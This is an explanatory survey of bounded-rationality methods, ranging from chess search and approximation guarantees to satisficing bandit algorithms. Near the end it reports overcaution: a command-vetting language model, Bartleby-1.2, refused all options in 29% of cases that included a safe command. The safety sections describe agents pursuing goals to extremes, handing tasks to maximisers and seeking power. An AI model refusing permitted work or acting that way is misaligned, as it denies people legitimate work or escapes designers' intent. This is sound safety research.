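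## Approximation, simplification, stored results and information costs

After listing an agent's limits, a modeller can still choose among several ways to work within them. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two that business planners had used since the Second World War. The planners needed methods that could recommend a decision from the figures a company had, using desk calculators and later computers. Some simplified the problem until they could compute its best answer. Others kept a more realistic model and looked for an answer that was good enough. Simon thought that neither approach was better in general.

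Suppose a factory makes one batch of a product, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 units. Each unsold unit costs €1 and each missing unit costs €4. One planner simplifies by treating the cost as the square of the gap between production and demand. The best batch is then the average demand, 100, however widely demand varies. A second planner keeps the true costs, tries batches of 90, 100, 110 and 120 in turn, and takes the first with an expected cost of €20 or less. The table gives the expected cost of each planner's choice, both for this factory and for one where a missing unit costs €1.20.

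| Cost of a missing unit | Optimum for the simplified problem | Satisficing with true costs | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | €25 | €16.25 | €16 |
| €1.20 | €11 | €14.75 | €10.91 |

In the first factory, the simplification leaves out the fact that running short is much worse than overproducing, and the satisficer does better with a batch of 110. In the second factory, the simplification is almost true, and the satisficer stops too soon, at 90. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, but the planners couldn't fill in the last column for a realistic problem.

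Simon made a similar point about the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. The law works well only where air resistance hardly matters, so its success does not justify unrealistic assumptions in general.

People also simplify their goals. In the 1930s Simon studied playgrounds in Milwaukee that the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers seemed to agree on the aims but constantly disagreed about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve, so each substituted a more immediate goal that was easier to think about. One wanted a green space in a crowded city, and the other wanted a place where children could play with adult guidance. These goals led them to different conclusions about how to divide the money.

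### Looking only a few moves ahead

Chess programs have long simplified the game by cutting it short, as Shannon proposed in 1950. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each position it reaches is, and works backwards as if the game ended there. Shannon's estimate mostly counted pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three.

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The estimated values to White, in pawns, are 1 and 3 for the positions after A, and −2 and 6 for the positions after B. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth 1 and B is worth −2. White therefore plays A, which is the best move in a game that stops after one reply and is scored by these estimates, but may not be the best move in chess.

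With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead (one by each player) means scoring 900 positions. Looking four ahead means scoring 810,000, and looking six ahead means scoring 729 million. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip many of these positions without getting a worse answer. For example, once White knows that A is worth 1 and that one reply to B leads to −2, the other reply to B no longer matters, because Black can already hold White to −2. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, it scores only 1,799 of the 810,000 positions. Apart from ties, the order affects only how long the search takes, whereas a satisficer's search order can change which option it chooses.

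The simplification causes errors when the search stops partway through an exchange. If the last move in a line is White's queen taking a defended pawn, the program counts a gain of one pawn for White. But Black takes the queen on the next move, leaving White down by the value of eight pawns. To avoid such errors, Shannon recommended estimating only quiet positions, where no important captures are pending. Looking one move deeper usually helps, but it can replace a right choice with a wrong one if the extra move starts an exchange that the program doesn't follow to the end.

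Guaranteeing the quality of a program's moves in real chess would require very accurate estimates of the value of positions. If every estimate is within some error of the true value, the chosen move is within twice that error of the best move. The true value of a chess position is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A program whose estimates were always within 0.2 of the true value would choose moves within 0.4 of the best, and since different values are at least ½ apart, it would play perfectly. No one can promise estimates that accurate, so designers instead test the program in games against others, and often run the search as an anytime algorithm.

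### Coming within a fixed factor of the best

For some problems, a fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one, even when nobody knows what the best one is. Suppose a city wants a camera on at least one end of every street, using as few cameras as possible. Computer scientists call this problem Vertex Cover. A simple method is to pick any street without a camera, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every street has a camera.

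This method never uses more than twice the smallest possible number of cameras. No two of the streets it picks share a junction, because a street that touched an earlier one would already have a camera. Any solution therefore needs a separate camera for each of those streets, and the method uses two. If it picks 30 streets and installs 60 cameras, no plan could use fewer than 30.

Another well-studied problem, Max-Cut, is to divide people into two rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best known fast methods guarantee a solution at most twice the smallest possible size for Vertex Cover and at least about 87.8% of the maximum for Max-Cut.

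Unless P equals NP, no fast method can improve either guarantee by any fixed amount. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model that doing so is NP-hard. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for all the problems whose solutions are easy to check.) Earlier proofs for Vertex Cover had ruled out only factors below about 1.41. The new proof rules out even 1.99, so no fast method, however clever, can improve the simple camera method's guarantee to that factor.

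The same collection proves the unique games conjecture. Roughly, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) explains, the conjecture is that satisfying many constraints at once can stay extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable. In some versions of the problem, 99% of the constraints can hold together, yet finding a way to satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard. Liu's results on interpreting evidence are similar. If an agent keeps lowering its aspiration level, some option will eventually be acceptable, but finding it might still be intractable.

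Worst-case guarantees can also be far too pessimistic about a particular problem. For round trips where a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. *Dual Charging for Half-Integral TSP* (2025) cites a 2023 method by Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan with a factor just below 1.5. *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (2026) gets below a factor of 2 in less time than it takes to read the whole table of distances. By contrast, Cook and colleagues' tour of the Korean bars is the shortest possible.

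A guarantee of this kind resembles an aspiration level, but "within 10 per cent of the best" and "at least 90" are the same requirement only if the best option is worth 100. If the best is worth 60, any option worth at least 54 meets the first requirement, but none meets the second. If the best is worth 300, an option worth 90 meets the second requirement, but the first requires at least 270. An agent can check whether an option is worth at least 90 by looking at that option alone, but to check that it is within 10 per cent of the best, the agent also needs a limit on how good the best could be, like the one provided by the 30 streets that each need a camera.

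The relative standard also depends on what the designer measures. Suppose a city has 100 junctions and needs only 50 cameras. The camera method might put one at every junction, which is within a factor of 2 of the minimum. But if the city cares about how many junctions stay free of cameras, it gets none when it could have had 50. The problem is worse in expected utility theory, where utilities have no natural zero. If two options are worth 0 and 100, adding 1,000 to both changes no choice, but it puts the worse option within 10 per cent of the better one.

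An aspiration level avoids this problem because the designer can add 1,000 to the level too. It is the better requirement when a fixed amount matters in itself, such as the load a bridge has to carry. A relative guarantee is better when the designer has no idea how good the options will be.

### Storing the results

An agent that faces the same kind of problem repeatedly can work out a solution once and reuse it. Simon's lecture mentions one example, the formal procedures that firms use to decide when to reorder stock. Suppose a shop sells 10 lamps a day, delivery takes four days, and the owner wants 15 to spare. The owner calculates that the shop should reorder when 55 lamps are left, and after that an assistant only has to compare the stock with that number. Simon reported some agreement that such procedures had significantly reduced the stocks held by American firms.

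Chess programs can also look up stored results. Programmers have worked backwards from finished games to build tables that give the outcome of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so programs don't have to estimate the outcome of those positions.

But tables soon become too large, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of entries, as it did in Savage's complete plan for life. A designer can shrink the table by training a network on some of the cases and using it to fill in the rest.

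Statisticians use this approach for the kind of problem that Liu proved intractable in general. A drug regulator who sees many trials of the same design could simulate thousands of them with drugs of known safety, and train a network to map a test result directly to a decision. Liu cites several methods like this, including work by Le and colleagues in 2017 on training networks to interpret evidence. Liu's proofs don't rule out these methods, because the proofs concern a single procedure that must work for every process that could produce evidence, whereas a network trained for one trial design only has to work for that design.

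Storing results saves computation only if the problem comes up often enough. If solving a problem from scratch takes 10 seconds, training a network takes 100 hours, and the trained network answers in a hundredth of a second, training saves time overall only after about 36,000 problems, so it would be wasteful for a decision that someone makes once.

Stored answers can also go out of date. If the lamp supplier starts taking ten days to deliver, 55 lamps will last only five and a half days, and an assistant who just follows the rule won't notice until the shelves are empty. A network may also give high-confidence answers to cases unlike any in its training. Somebody therefore has to decide when to stop trusting the stored answer and think again. This is a metareasoning problem, but it comes up much less often than the original decision.

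### Putting a price on information

The economist Christopher Sims studied why people respond slowly and somewhat erratically to prices and other news that they could easily look up. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) treats attention as a channel with limited capacity, like an internet connection. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. People can't take in everything, so they choose what to learn and how precisely to learn it.

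A later review, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, sets out the usual version of the theory. The agent maximises

expected utility − λ × information processed

where λ is the price of a unit of information. The amount of information is the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *p* log *p* over the probabilities *p* of the possible states. The theory predicts that people make random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, and that they pay more attention to things that vary more. It can also explain why a shop that could charge any price alternates between a regular price and a sale price. By considering only two prices, the manager avoids spending attention on small differences.

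Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach a similar theory from physics. Any machine that processes information has to change its physical state, which takes energy. They start from the agent's default probabilities *p*₀, which describe how it would choose without any thought, and charge it for moving away from them. The agent maximises

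Σ *p*(*x*) × *U*(*x*) − (1/β) × Σ *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

where *U*(*x*) is the utility of option *x*, and β is high when processing is cheap. The solution is to choose each option with probability

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) × e^(β*U*(*x*)) / Σ *p*₀(*y*) × e^(β*U*(*y*))

The sum on the bottom runs over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a commuter takes the bus 80% of the time by default and the train 20%. Today the train is worth 1 and the bus is worth 0, so the chance of taking the train is 0.2e^β / (0.2e^β + 0.8).

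| β | Chance of taking the train |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

The commuter mostly follows habit at low β and almost always takes the better option at high β. At β = 1, the commuter's expected utility is 0.40 and the information cost is 0.11, for a net result of about 0.30. Pure habit would give 0.20. Always taking the train would give −0.61, because the information cost of completely overcoming the habit is 1.61. The commuter has no aspiration level, and the choice depends on how much better the train is. A satisficer who wanted at least 0.5 would reject the bus and take the train every time, whether the train was worth 0.6 or 60.

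Ortega and Braun take the default probabilities as given. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the same rule, with β = 1/λ, for an agent who also works out the best defaults from what it knows about the options. Choosing the defaults this way can make a large difference. Suppose the train is better on one day in five, the bus is better on the others, and the right choice is always worth 1 more than the wrong one. At β = 1, the best policy is to take the bus every day and never check which is better. At β = 2, some checking is worthwhile, and the commuter takes the train on 47% of the days when it is better and 2% of the days when it isn't.

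Choosing the defaults also solves an old puzzle about duplicates. If a train and a red bus are equally good, the rule with equal defaults gives each a 50% chance. Adding an identical blue bus reduces the train's chance to a third, although the commuter has gained no real alternative. For Matějka and McKay's agent, the duplicate doesn't change the train's chance if the agent already knows that the two buses are equally good.

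To do this, the agent needs to know a lot, including the probabilities of all the pay-offs, which is the kind of demand Simon objected to. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent can search at random until its resources run out, without solving the equation, and an observer can then describe its choices with the formula. In their example, an agent draws balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn, puts each back, and keeps track of the highest number. About 2% of draws produce a 10. If each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, the agent should stop after about 35 draws, and about half the time it will stop without having seen a 10.

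They compare β to the number of draws, but the comparison is loose. An agent that draws twice from two equally common options has a 75% chance of finding the better one, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. At β = 1, the formula gives 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. To match the formula, a random searcher would have to draw more often when the gap was large, but it can't know the gap before it searches.

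The number of bits in an answer can also be a poor measure of what it costs to get. Sims imagines the head of a drug company who could run a clinical trial, test two packages on a group of consumers, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each action has two equally likely results, each yields one bit, but the trial costs far more than stepping outside. Sims therefore limits the theory to information that is already available and only has to be absorbed.

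Information costs are also hard to apply to pure computation. In chess, the rules and the position determine both whether it is White's turn and whether White can force a win. Both are yes-or-no questions, but only the second is intractable. Ortega and Braun leave the connection between their costs and the time and memory that algorithms need for future work. For now, information costs are a better model of people who don't read everything in front of them than of programs that run out of time.

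### The methods side by side

| Method | What is limited | What stops the computation | What the designer must supply | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Options examined | An option meets the aspiration level | The level, the order of search and a rule for changing the level | The option meets the level, if the agent has judged it correctly |
| Optimal search | Options examined | No further look is worth its cost | Search costs and probabilities | The highest expected gain after costs, if the probabilities are right |
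| Simple heuristics | Information used | For take-the-best, the first difference between the options | The attributes and their order | Nothing in general; designers test accuracy on new cases |
| Metareasoning | Time spent thinking | No further computation seems worth its cost | The cost of time and a forecast of improvement | The best stopping time, if the forecast is right and the method exact |
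| Bounded optimality | The machine | The program's own stopping rule | The machine, the environments and a utility function | No other program on the machine has a higher average score |
| Simplifying the problem | The problem, such as the number of moves ahead | The program solves the simplified problem | The simplification and an estimate of what it leaves out | The best answer to the simplified problem only |
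| Approximation with a guarantee | Accuracy | The algorithm finishes | An algorithm and a proof | An answer within a fixed factor of the best |
| Stored results | Computation at the moment of choice | The agent looks up the answer or runs the network once | Solved problems or training cases | Correct answers for cases in an exact table; none for a network on unfamiliar cases |
| A price on information | Information about the options | More information would cost more than it is worth | Utilities, the price, and default probabilities or beliefs about pay-offs | The best balance of utility and information at that price, if the agent follows the rule |

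## The view that satisficing can be made a specification for artificial agents

Critics object that satisficing requires somebody to supply an aspiration level, and engineers have made the same complaint. In *Satisficing Revisited*, Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) called Simon's procedure "under-specified" and looked for a rule, based on weighing costs against benefits, that would be precise enough for designing machines. Researchers who build learning programs have since treated the level as given and asked what a program can guarantee once it has one.

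### Satisficing regret

Most of this work concerns *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The agent learns about an option only by choosing it, so it has to balance trying uncertain options against using those that have done well.

Suppose a firm orders parts from three suppliers and earns 1 for every delivery that arrives on time. Supplier A is on time for 90% of orders, B for 80% and C for 50%, but the firm doesn't know this. *Regret* is the reward the firm can expect to lose compared with always using the best supplier, so each order from B adds 0.1 and each order from C adds 0.4. *Satisficing regret* counts only shortfalls below a threshold *S*. Over all the choices, it is

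Σ max(*S* − average reward of the chosen option, 0)

With a threshold of 0.75, each order from C adds 0.25 to the firm's satisficing regret, and orders from A and B add nothing. If the firm tries each supplier ten times and then settles on B, its ordinary regret is 102 after 1,000 orders and 1,002 after 10,000, while its satisficing regret stays at 2.5.

A good learning method would do much better than this on ordinary regret, but its regret would still keep growing. T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that does well across bandit problems must keep trying the worse options, and that the number of these trials grows with the logarithm of the number of choices made. For example, if rewards have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and one option is 0.2 worse than the best, each tenfold increase in the number of choices made eventually adds about 115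 trials of the worse option and 23 points of regret. The agent can't stop checking, because an option that looks second-best may have given low rewards by chance, and wrongly rejecting the best option would add more regret over a longer series.

An agent with a threshold doesn't have to compare its current option with an unknown best one. If an option's true average is 0.2 above the threshold, the chance that its average over *n* trials falls below the threshold is at most e^(−0.02*n*). These chances add up to less than 50 over an endless series of trials, so the agent can expect the average to fall below the threshold fewer than 50 times. After the last of these, it can stay with the option forever.

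It still has to keep checking its results. A firm that tried each supplier ten times and then stopped checking might settle on C after a lucky run and lose 0.25 on every later order.

### SAT-UCB

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SAT-UCB:

1. Try every option once.
2. If any option's average so far reaches the threshold, choose one of those options.
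3. Otherwise, give each option an optimistic estimate, which is its average plus an allowance that is larger for options with fewer trials. If any of these estimates reach the threshold, choose one of those options at random.
4. Otherwise, choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate.

Step 4 is UCB1, a standard method for keeping ordinary regret low. The agent uses it only when the threshold seems unreachable.

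Michel and colleagues proved that if the best option exceeds the threshold by *e*, each option that falls short by *d* adds at most

*d* + 2/*d* + 7*d*/*e*²

to satisficing regret, however many choices the agent makes. For the firm, *d* is 0.25 and *e* is 0.15, so the limit is about 86. This is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on the threshold. If the firm wants 85% of its orders on time, only A is good enough, by just 0.05, and the limit rises to nearly 1,200.

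In their experiments, an agent chose among 20 options with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Four options met the threshold of 0.8. SAT-UCB soon settled on one of them, while UCB1 kept exploring and its satisficing regret kept growing. A simpler version, SAT-UCB+, which skips step 3, did even better, but Michel and colleagues could not prove that its satisficing regret stays bounded.

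If no option meets the threshold, an agent's satisficing regret grows in proportion to the number of choices it makes, whatever it does. A firm that wanted 95% of its orders on time would fall short by at least 0.05 every time. SAT-UCB falls back on UCB1 in this case, so its ordinary regret still grows only logarithmically. In the experiments with an unattainable threshold, it usually did slightly worse than UCB1 at first and caught up later. A cruder algorithm that chose at random whenever every average was below the threshold would keep choosing mostly at random forever.

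The threshold also gives the agent information. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had already shown that an agent can keep even its *ordinary* regret bounded if it knows a number between the average rewards of the best and second-best options. The firm's threshold of 85% is such a number, since only A meets it. Part of the advantage over standard methods therefore comes from what the designer already knew.

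Satisficing can reduce the number of trials an agent needs in bandit problems. Michel and colleagues note that computation isn't an issue in these problems, and that in the worst case a satisficing agent still has to explore every option.

### More options and changing conditions

The term 2/*d* in the guarantee becomes very large when an option only just misses the threshold. An option that falls short by 0.001 adds 2,000 to the limit, although choosing it 1,000 times would lose only 1 point. When the options are prices, which can vary continuously, some may miss the threshold by so little that the guarantee becomes useless.

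*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) removes this problem with an algorithm called SELECT. It runs an existing learning method for a while, picks at random one of the options that method tried, and tests that option repeatedly. It then stays with the option until a cautious estimate of its average reward falls below the threshold, and starts a new round. The bound on its satisficing regret depends on how far the best option exceeds the threshold, not on how narrowly other options miss it. If the threshold is unattainable, SELECT keeps the original method's guarantee on ordinary regret. In a pricing test based on real avocado sales, it did better than competing algorithms whether or not the threshold was attainable.

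A method with low average regret can still have a small chance of a very large loss. Feng and colleagues therefore added a version called SELECT-LITE, which makes very large satisficing regret extremely unlikely while keeping the average bounded. For ordinary regret, no method can make very large losses that unlikely if its average regret grows only logarithmically.

These guarantees assume that average rewards never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that a single change at an unknown time is enough to make satisficing regret grow with the logarithm of the number of choices made, even if some option always exceeds the threshold. For instance, the firm has to notice if B's deliveries become unreliable. Over a longer series it has more chances of a false alarm, so it needs stronger evidence before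 leaving B, and it loses money while collecting it. Satisficing regret can stay bounded if one option is satisfactory throughout and no satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory, but a firm could rarely count on these conditions.

An agent's choices can also change the situation it faces next. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner extend satisficing regret to such problems in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*. Treating every complete policy as one option in a bandit problem would be hopeless, since 30 situations with two actions each allow about a billion policies. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) applies satisficing regret to agents with limited resources, and *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) applies it to the choice of beams and data rates in wireless networks.

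### How sure the agent has to be

An agent that learns from noisy results can't be certain that an option meets its threshold. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) therefore gives the agent two parameters. The *satisfaction* threshold *M* is the average reward an option must reach, and the *sufficiency* parameter δ is the allowed probability that the option falls short. With *M* at 0.75 and δ at 0.05, the agent accepts an option once it is more than 95% sure that the option's average is at least 0.75. If δ is 0, the agent never stops exploring, because no finite number of trials makes it certain.

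By their measure, an agent incurs no regret once it is sure enough, even if it is wrong. A firm that became 96% sure of supplier C after a lucky run would have no regret while half its deliveries arrived late. Michel and colleagues also showed that Reverdy and colleagues were wrong to argue that, with δ at 0, regret must keep growing even when several options are satisfactory. The proof assumed that the agent has to identify every satisfactory option, but it needs to identify only one.

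The threshold can apply to each reward instead of the average. Suppose an animal needs 8 units of food every day. One patch yields 10 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another yields 12 with a standard deviation of 10. If yields are normally distributed, the first patch provides enough food on 98% of days and the second on only 66%. The designer therefore has to specify whether the threshold applies to each reward or to the average.

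*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) studies agents whose scores only roughly follow Simon's two values, 0 and 1. Li, Wang and Zhou used a proof-checking program to verify that if every score differs from the correct value by no more than a fixed tolerance smaller than ½, the scores fit only one threshold. At a tolerance of ½, an agent that scored everything at 0.5 would fit any threshold. The proof makes the idea exact, but the threshold and the tolerance still have to be supplied.

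### Settling for nearly the best

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) defines an option as "good enough" if it is within a margin ε of the best. The agent looks for the first such option, because finding the best may take too long.

They illustrate this with a huge number of options whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A popular method called Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. With so many options, some untried option is almost certainly better than any it has found, so it tries a new one every time and keeps earning 0.5 on average. An agent that settles on the first option worth at least 0.9 needs only ten tries on average to find it.

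How much this helps depends on how heavily the agent weights future rewards. If each period's reward counts for 99% as much as the previous period's, Thompson sampling has a total regret of 50, while the satisficing version can keep it to 10 or less. At 99.99%, the figures are 5,000 and 100. This resembles McCall's job search, except that the agent loses reward while searching instead of paying a fee for each look. As in McCall's problem, the designer can calculate the best margin only by knowing how rewards are distributed and how good the best could be.

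### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

An agent that doesn't know what it can achieve needs a rule for adjusting its level, which Simon left vague. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, published in November 2026, tests such a rule as part of a method called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. The agent gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward − *S*)

and chooses the option with the highest value.

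Suppose the agent has tried option X 80 times with an average reward of 0.6, and option Y 20 times with an average of 0.5. If the threshold *S* is 0.55, X is worth 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and Y is worth −0.01, so the agent chooses X. If *S* is 0.7, X is worth −0.08 and Y is worth −0.04, so the agent chooses Y, although Y has done worse. The agent therefore tends to choose options it has rarely tried when nothing meets the threshold, and options it has tried often when something does. With *S* at 0.45, for example, it would keep choosing X even if Y's average over its 20 trials were 0.7.

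The formula also makes the agent's estimate of an abandoned option's reward drift back towards the threshold. Adding *S* to the option's value gives this estimate, which is a weighted average of *S* and the results so far. If *S* is 0.6 and an option averaged 0.2 over 50 of the first 100 trials, its estimate is 0.4. If the agent never tries it again, the estimate rises to 0.58 by trial 1,000, even though the agent has kept all its earlier results.

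Akihiro Tamatsukuri and Tatsuji Takahashi proved that the method's ordinary regret stays bounded if the level *S* lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best options. But an agent with an unattainable level never settles on one option. In simulations with eight options and a level of 1, its regret grew in proportion to the number of choices it made.

The 2026 paper's remedy lowers the aspiration level to slightly above the best average so far, with a margin that shrinks as evidence against the other options accumulates. If the best option has averaged 0.8 and its only rival 0.6, the level is about 0.91 after ten trials of the rival and 0.80 after fifty. In the simulations, this version had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, but the proof for a fixed level doesn't cover it. The rule also never raises a level that starts too low, so a designer who doesn't know what is achievable would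 start high, and the agent would then be using its aspiration level to look for the best option.

### Selten's theory in a language model

Selten's firm raised and lowered its targets for several goals without fixing how much of one goal was worth giving up for another. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues built this procedure into Bartleby-1.2, a small language model that decides which of several proposed commands a software agent may carry out (*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, 2026).

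The model scores each command from 0 to 4 on four goals, such as speed and system integrity. The operator supplies a target for each goal, an order of urgency, and the goal to sacrifice first when no command meets all the targets. The operator also sets a *survival floor* for each goal, which is the lowest score the model may accept. If every command falls below at least one floor, the model refuses them all. For example, it should refuse if the only ways to free disk space are to wipe a live database or to crack the administrator's password.

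Bartleby-1.2 refused all 80 sets of commands in which every option was destructive. So did a model of the same size that had "refuse" as an extra option, so this result doesn't depend on Selten's theory. When the operator changed the priorities, Bartleby-1.2 changed its choices correctly in 47 of 48 cases, while the simpler model did so in none. When the operator moved the floors, Bartleby-1.2 was right in only 24 of 48 cases. It was also overcautious, refusing everything in 29% of the cases that included a safe command.

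A third model, which read the operator's priorities as ordinary text, did slightly worse than Bartleby-1.2 on this test suite and slightly better on another. The main advantage of Selten's procedure here is that the operator can trace each refusal to a particular floor. But a floor protects the system only if the model scores the command correctly.

### Satisficing as restraint

Some AI safety researchers propose satisficing for another reason, which is to keep a capable agent from pursuing a goal to extremes. Doing so is dangerous when the agent's utility function leaves out things that people care about. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

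A bare threshold doesn't prevent extreme behaviour. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Unlike a maximiser, it has no reason to turn the universe into paperclips or keep recounting its ten, but it has no reason to avoid extreme plans either. It could meet the threshold by buying a box of paperclips or by building a second agent that makes as many as it can. Maximising is an effective way to satisfice, and the agent may take whichever acceptable plan it considers first.

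In a bandit problem, it doesn't matter which satisfactory option the agent picks, because the reward measures everything that counts. When a measure leaves out something that counts, a harmless option and a disastrous one can both meet the threshold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* chooses at random from the better actions in a range of ordinary ones. The designer supplies a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, such as the likelihood that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction *q* of the base probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability.

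Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one of them would cause a disaster that the scores don't reflect. The table gives the worst case, in which the disastrous action ranks first.

| *q* | Average score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100% |

When *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and when *q* is 0.0001, it is a maximiser. For values in between, no action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of choosing an action at random from that distribution. If that harm is 0.0001 and *q* is 0.01, the limit is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01.

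The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more. *When to use quantilization* explains that this result assumes the effects missing from the utility function are never beneficial. If they could be, large harms and large benefits might cancel out in the base distribution, and its average would be a poor guide to what happens near the top of the ranking.

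A quantilizer can also usually avoid handing its task to a maximiser. If one ordinary action in a million hands the task over, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will do so, on average, at most once in 10,000 choices.

This limit also applies to good ideas. If people would come up with a brilliant plan once in 100,000 attempts, the same quantilizer finds it at most once in 1,000. Such an agent is safer than a maximiser partly because it is less able to do anything unusual.

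The limit on risk also applies only to a single choice, and risk accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that runs a separate 1% risk of disaster each time has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 choices, compared with about 1% for an agent that acts at random from the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Quantilizing is therefore about as hard as ordinary optimising, so it limits risk without saving much computation.

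A more basic difficulty is finding a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions come from. Human behaviour is a natural choice for tasks that people already do, but it offers little guidance on actions that only a very capable agent could take. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a different objection, arguing that agents tend to seek power because their decision rules can be redirected towards many goals, and that rules other than maximising, including quantilizing, can have this property.

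### Aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues in the SatisfIA project want to remove that preference by giving the agent a target instead of a score to raise. *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* describes agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations. In the simplest case, the agent must make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number, according to *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*.

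Suppose an aspiration-based agent has a target of 10 paperclips and can take a small action that produces 4 or a larger one that produces 20. It meets the target on average by taking the larger action with probability 0.375, because 0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 4 = 10. Simon's satisficer would take the larger action. For the aspiration-based agent, a plan certain to produce 20 paperclips would miss the target, as would one certain to produce a million.

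But an expected value of ten doesn't rule out extremes either. A plan with a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a million paperclips, and otherwise none, meets the target exactly. The designer needs another way to choose among the plans that qualify, such as a preference for less variable results or fewer side effects. This is the old problem of choosing among several acceptable options, but an agent that doesn't have to maximise its score can choose the safest. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once, so the designer doesn't have to combine them into one utility function.

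*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doesn't expect weaker optimisation to add enough safety to justify making an agent worse at everything it does. It does accept the intuition behind the idea, which is that an agent has to optimise harder to find a harmful shortcut than to do what its designers want. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, because this can prevent elaborate schemes without making the agent worse at short tasks.

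The size of the loss depends on the task. In the table of 10,000 actions, choosing from the top tenth gives up only five points out of 100. If only one ordinary action in a million solves the problem, the same agent will almost always fail.

### Choosing the threshold

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian called for a property that designers can prove a program has, and the work on bandits largely meets that demand. SAT-UCB specifies which option to try next and what to do when none is good enough, and Michel and colleagues proved a limit on its losses. Designers can now compare two satisficing programs with the same threshold by their satisficing regret.

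Satisficing regret doesn't measure whether the threshold is sensible. A firm that set the threshold at 0 would have no regret whichever supplier it used. This hardly matters when the threshold is a real requirement, because the specification is then complete once the requirement is written down. Feng and colleagues mention cloud services that have to answer at least 99% of requests within a time limit, and shops that aim to have products in stock 90% to 95% of the time.

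When the threshold is a guess about what the agent can get, the methods for setting it depend on the best option. Russo and Van Roy measure their margin from the best option, and the adjusted version of Risk-sensitive Satisficing moves its level towards that option's value. Both rules are more exact than Simon's vague principle, but a designer who uses them is treating satisficing as a way to optimise.

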